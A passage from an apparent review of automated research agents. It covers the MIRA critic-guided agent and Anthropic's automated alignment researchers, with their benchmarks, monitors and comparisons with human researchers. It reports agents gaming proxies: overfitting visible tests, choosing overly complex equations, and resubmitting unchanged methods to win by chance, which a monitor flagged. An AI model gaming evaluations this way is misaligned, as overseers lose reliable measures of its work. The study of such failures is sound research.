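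The researchers tested five critic designs on 50 new episodes in each of four environments, where an episode is one complete project. The design described above had the lowest root mean squared error, 0.110 below that of a similar critic that made a forecast at every token. That difference is slightly more than the gap between two neighbouring letters. With only five episodes from the new environment, pretraining on the other environments lowered the error by 0.053 compared with training on those five alone. All five designs are trained models, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the critic is than a simple rule, such as predicting the average improvement that other projects made from the same round onwards.

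### Gains and losses in four environments

For policy training, one 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fills every role. In the version the researchers call MIRA-AC, a single set of trained weights makes the forecasts and writes the work orders. Each episode has at most 20 rounds. The table gives results on the gold evaluation, which the agent never sees while it works.

| Environment | Measure | Untrained | Trained on this environment | Trained on the first three |
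|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding equations that fit data | Solved, of 100 | 50 | 60 | 63 |
| Discovering physical laws in simulations | Solved, of 100 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Improving small neural networks | Wins over untrained version, of 100 | – | 58 | 55 |
| Recovering causal graphs | Solved, of 100 | 76 | 48 | 84 |

The policy trained on three environments did better than the untrained one in all four, but the evidence is uneven. It is strongest for physics, where the trained policy had the higher gold score on 65 tasks and the untrained one on 26, although most of these gains were partial progress towards the law. For equations, the split was 58 to 32, but the software that runs the agent made it continue after an incomplete round in 57 of the trained policy's episodes and only 17 of the untrained policy's, which gave the trained policy more chances to improve. For neural networks, the trained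 policy won 55 times in 100, which could easily be due to chance.

Training on causal graphs alone made the agent much worse at them, with the number solved falling from 76 to 48. A version with a separate critic and a simpler form of forecast solved 84, so the environment isn't the obstacle. Each figure comes from one training run, and Samanta and colleagues don't measure how much results vary between runs, so the smaller gains in the table may be due to chance.

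The 84 in the last column is the transfer result, because the policy wasn't trained to choose experiments for causal graphs. But its weights started from a critic pretrained on all four environments, including causal graphs. The result shows that training in choosing experiments can carry over to an environment the model has already been trained to forecast, but not to a wholly new kind of research. In the equation and physics environments, the researchers trained and tested on the same tasks, so those gains may not extend to new problems of the same kind.

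GPT-5.5 compared 400 pairs of episodes without knowing which policy was which. It found that the trained policy more often ran a test that could separate competing ideas (28.0 percent of episodes, compared with 16.8) and less often kept trying minor variants of an unproductive idea (18.8 percent, compared with 33.5). The same habits could also hurt results. In one physics task, the trained agent found the right force law early, then used the rest of its experiments trying to raise a visible quality score, as expected when the reward never favours stopping. It ended with a gold score of 0.00085, while the untrained agent confirmed the law and scored 1.

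### How close the proxy is to the gold evaluation

Withholding the gold evaluation until after submission is a good safeguard because the agent can't tune its work to a score it never sees. The proxy-trained runs don't use the gold score in training either. If the agent exploits the proxy, the gold score should reveal it. But this works only if the two measures can diverge, and how much they differ varies widely across MIRA's environments.

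| Environment | Proxy the agent sees | Gold evaluation after submission |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | Error on a held-back fifth of the training data | Error on sealed test data of the same kind |
| Physics | Fit to trajectories from the agent's own experiments | Fit to new trajectories, plus GPT-5.5's grade for a written explanation |
| Neural networks | Ordinary and extrapolation tests | Retraining with five random seeds and harder tests |
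| Causal graphs | Number of wrong edges compared with the true graph | The same count for the same graph |

For causal graphs, the proxy and the gold evaluation use the same answer key, so there is no gap between them. After every round, the agent learns how many edges it has wrong according to that key. A gain on this task shows that the agent got better at raising the proxy, but not whether it would resist a misleading proxy. For equations, the proxy and the gold evaluation use the same kind of data, so most proxy gains should carry over.

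Even a small gap between the proxy and gold evaluators can matter. In one chemistry task, the trained agent noticed that its equation might not hold outside the data it had seen, then chose an even more complex one that cut the proxy error by a factor of more than 1,000. That equation received a gold score of 0, compared with 0.9998 for the untrained agent's simpler equation. In a neural-network task, the agent replaced the intended architecture with one suited to the visible tests and reached a proxy score of 0.985, but the gold evaluator marked the submission invalid. The gold evaluator detected both errors only after the agent had submitted its work.

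In a separate 48-hour project with GPT-6 Astra, MIRA redesigned a language model that applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Compared with the reference design, the new one lowered the proxy loss from 3.294 to 3.033 and the gold loss from 3.265 to 3.046, so about 84 percent of the proxy gain carried over to the gold loss. The two losses use the same measure on separate sets of text, so comparing them tests for overfitting to the smaller set rather than for choosing the wrong goal.

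Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish how well the method would work with systematically misaligned proxies. For new environments, they advise checking the proxy against gold outcomes on development tasks and redesigning it if the two disagree. This is sensible, but it selects for environments in which proxy training succeeds. A more demanding test would use proxies with known faults of different sizes, much as experiments with gold reward models do, and measure when the gold score starts to fall.

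### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

An agent can also search without a learned forecast if each trial takes little compute. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that look for training methods to fix one of ten faults in a small language model (2 to 7 billion parameters). The faults include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

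Four agents first survey the literature. Five researcher agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, picks a method, and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program evaluates the model and posts the score.

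The score starts from the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves on each benchmark:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75 percent of the gap to a perfect score of 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closes 75 percent on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores 0. An ordinary average would give it 50 percent. The geometric mean makes it harder to get a high overall score by exploiting one benchmark. When the researchers had agents optimise a single test of resistance to planted instructions, the best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that test, but widened it by 11.9 percent on one related test and closed 2.0 percent on another.

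Anthropic reports that, with the full set of benchmarks, the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. The agents use the literature and past results to decide what to try, then run it without a model forecasting the score.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research. Each person had up to eight hours per idea, and the team implemented each idea and ran it with three random seeds. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search.

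The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' best method came from roughly 150 scored attempts. The researchers point out that taking the best of so many noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. Being unable to revise is an especially large disadvantage under the geometric mean, because an idea that fails on one benchmark scores 0 however well it does on the others. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above 0 and passed the check on general abilities.

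On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while people closed 20 percent. The agents' figure is an average over several searches, and the human figure is an average over all the human proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Both methods trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gave without pressure.

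Another experiment suggests that the agents' advantage comes mostly from repeated trials. The team ran 30 searches that each started from a human idea and 30 that didn't, and the two groups reached similar scores. People with the same feedback and number of attempts might therefore do much better than they did here, but a human researcher costs $150 an hour, compared with about $4 an hour in model use for the agents.

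### Checks outside the leaderboard

Each fault had one benchmark that the agents never saw. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. As with MIRA, the hidden measure differs more from the optimised one in some cases than in others. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark consisted of other games from a collection the agents were already optimising for, while for planted instructions it used tasks with tools instead of plain text.

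The second check used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and another grades the conversation. The chosen methods made the models safer for almost every fault and conversation length. The team had used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so Petri is the more independent test. In the third check, the same methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

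In the audits, methods at the top of the leaderboard were little or no safer than those in the middle. For deception, methods near the bottom, the middle and the top had Petri scores of 8.1, 5.4 and 5.7, where lower is safer. For planted instructions, the scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. This levelling off could be the start of overoptimisation, or the small models may have had little room left to improve. Chen and colleagues treat the question as open because they audited only four methods for each of the two faults.

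Learned judges supply part of the agents' reward, although the agents don't use a learned forecast. Some benchmarks compare answers using fixed rules, others have a language model grade free text, and one uses a trained detector of unsupported claims. In Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the scenarios and grades the results. A method could therefore pass several checks at once by making a model sound honest to Claude without making it more honest. Having people grade a sample of the audit conversations would help rule this out.

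The check on general abilities, by contrast, uses only fixed rules, but it is too coarse to support Anthropic's statement that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. Scores on the instruction-following test IFEval fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the check usually doesn't detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all ten scores fell.

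Some agents also tried to exploit the evaluation. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best dataset closed 65 percent of the gap on Petri, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The agent was optimising for the Petri score in this trial, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

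The paper's current title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that existing benchmarks can measure. The method also requires trials short enough to run hundreds of them. Some faults may appear only during days of autonomous work, so each trial would be slow and expensive. For these faults, Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict whether a fix will work before anyone tests it.
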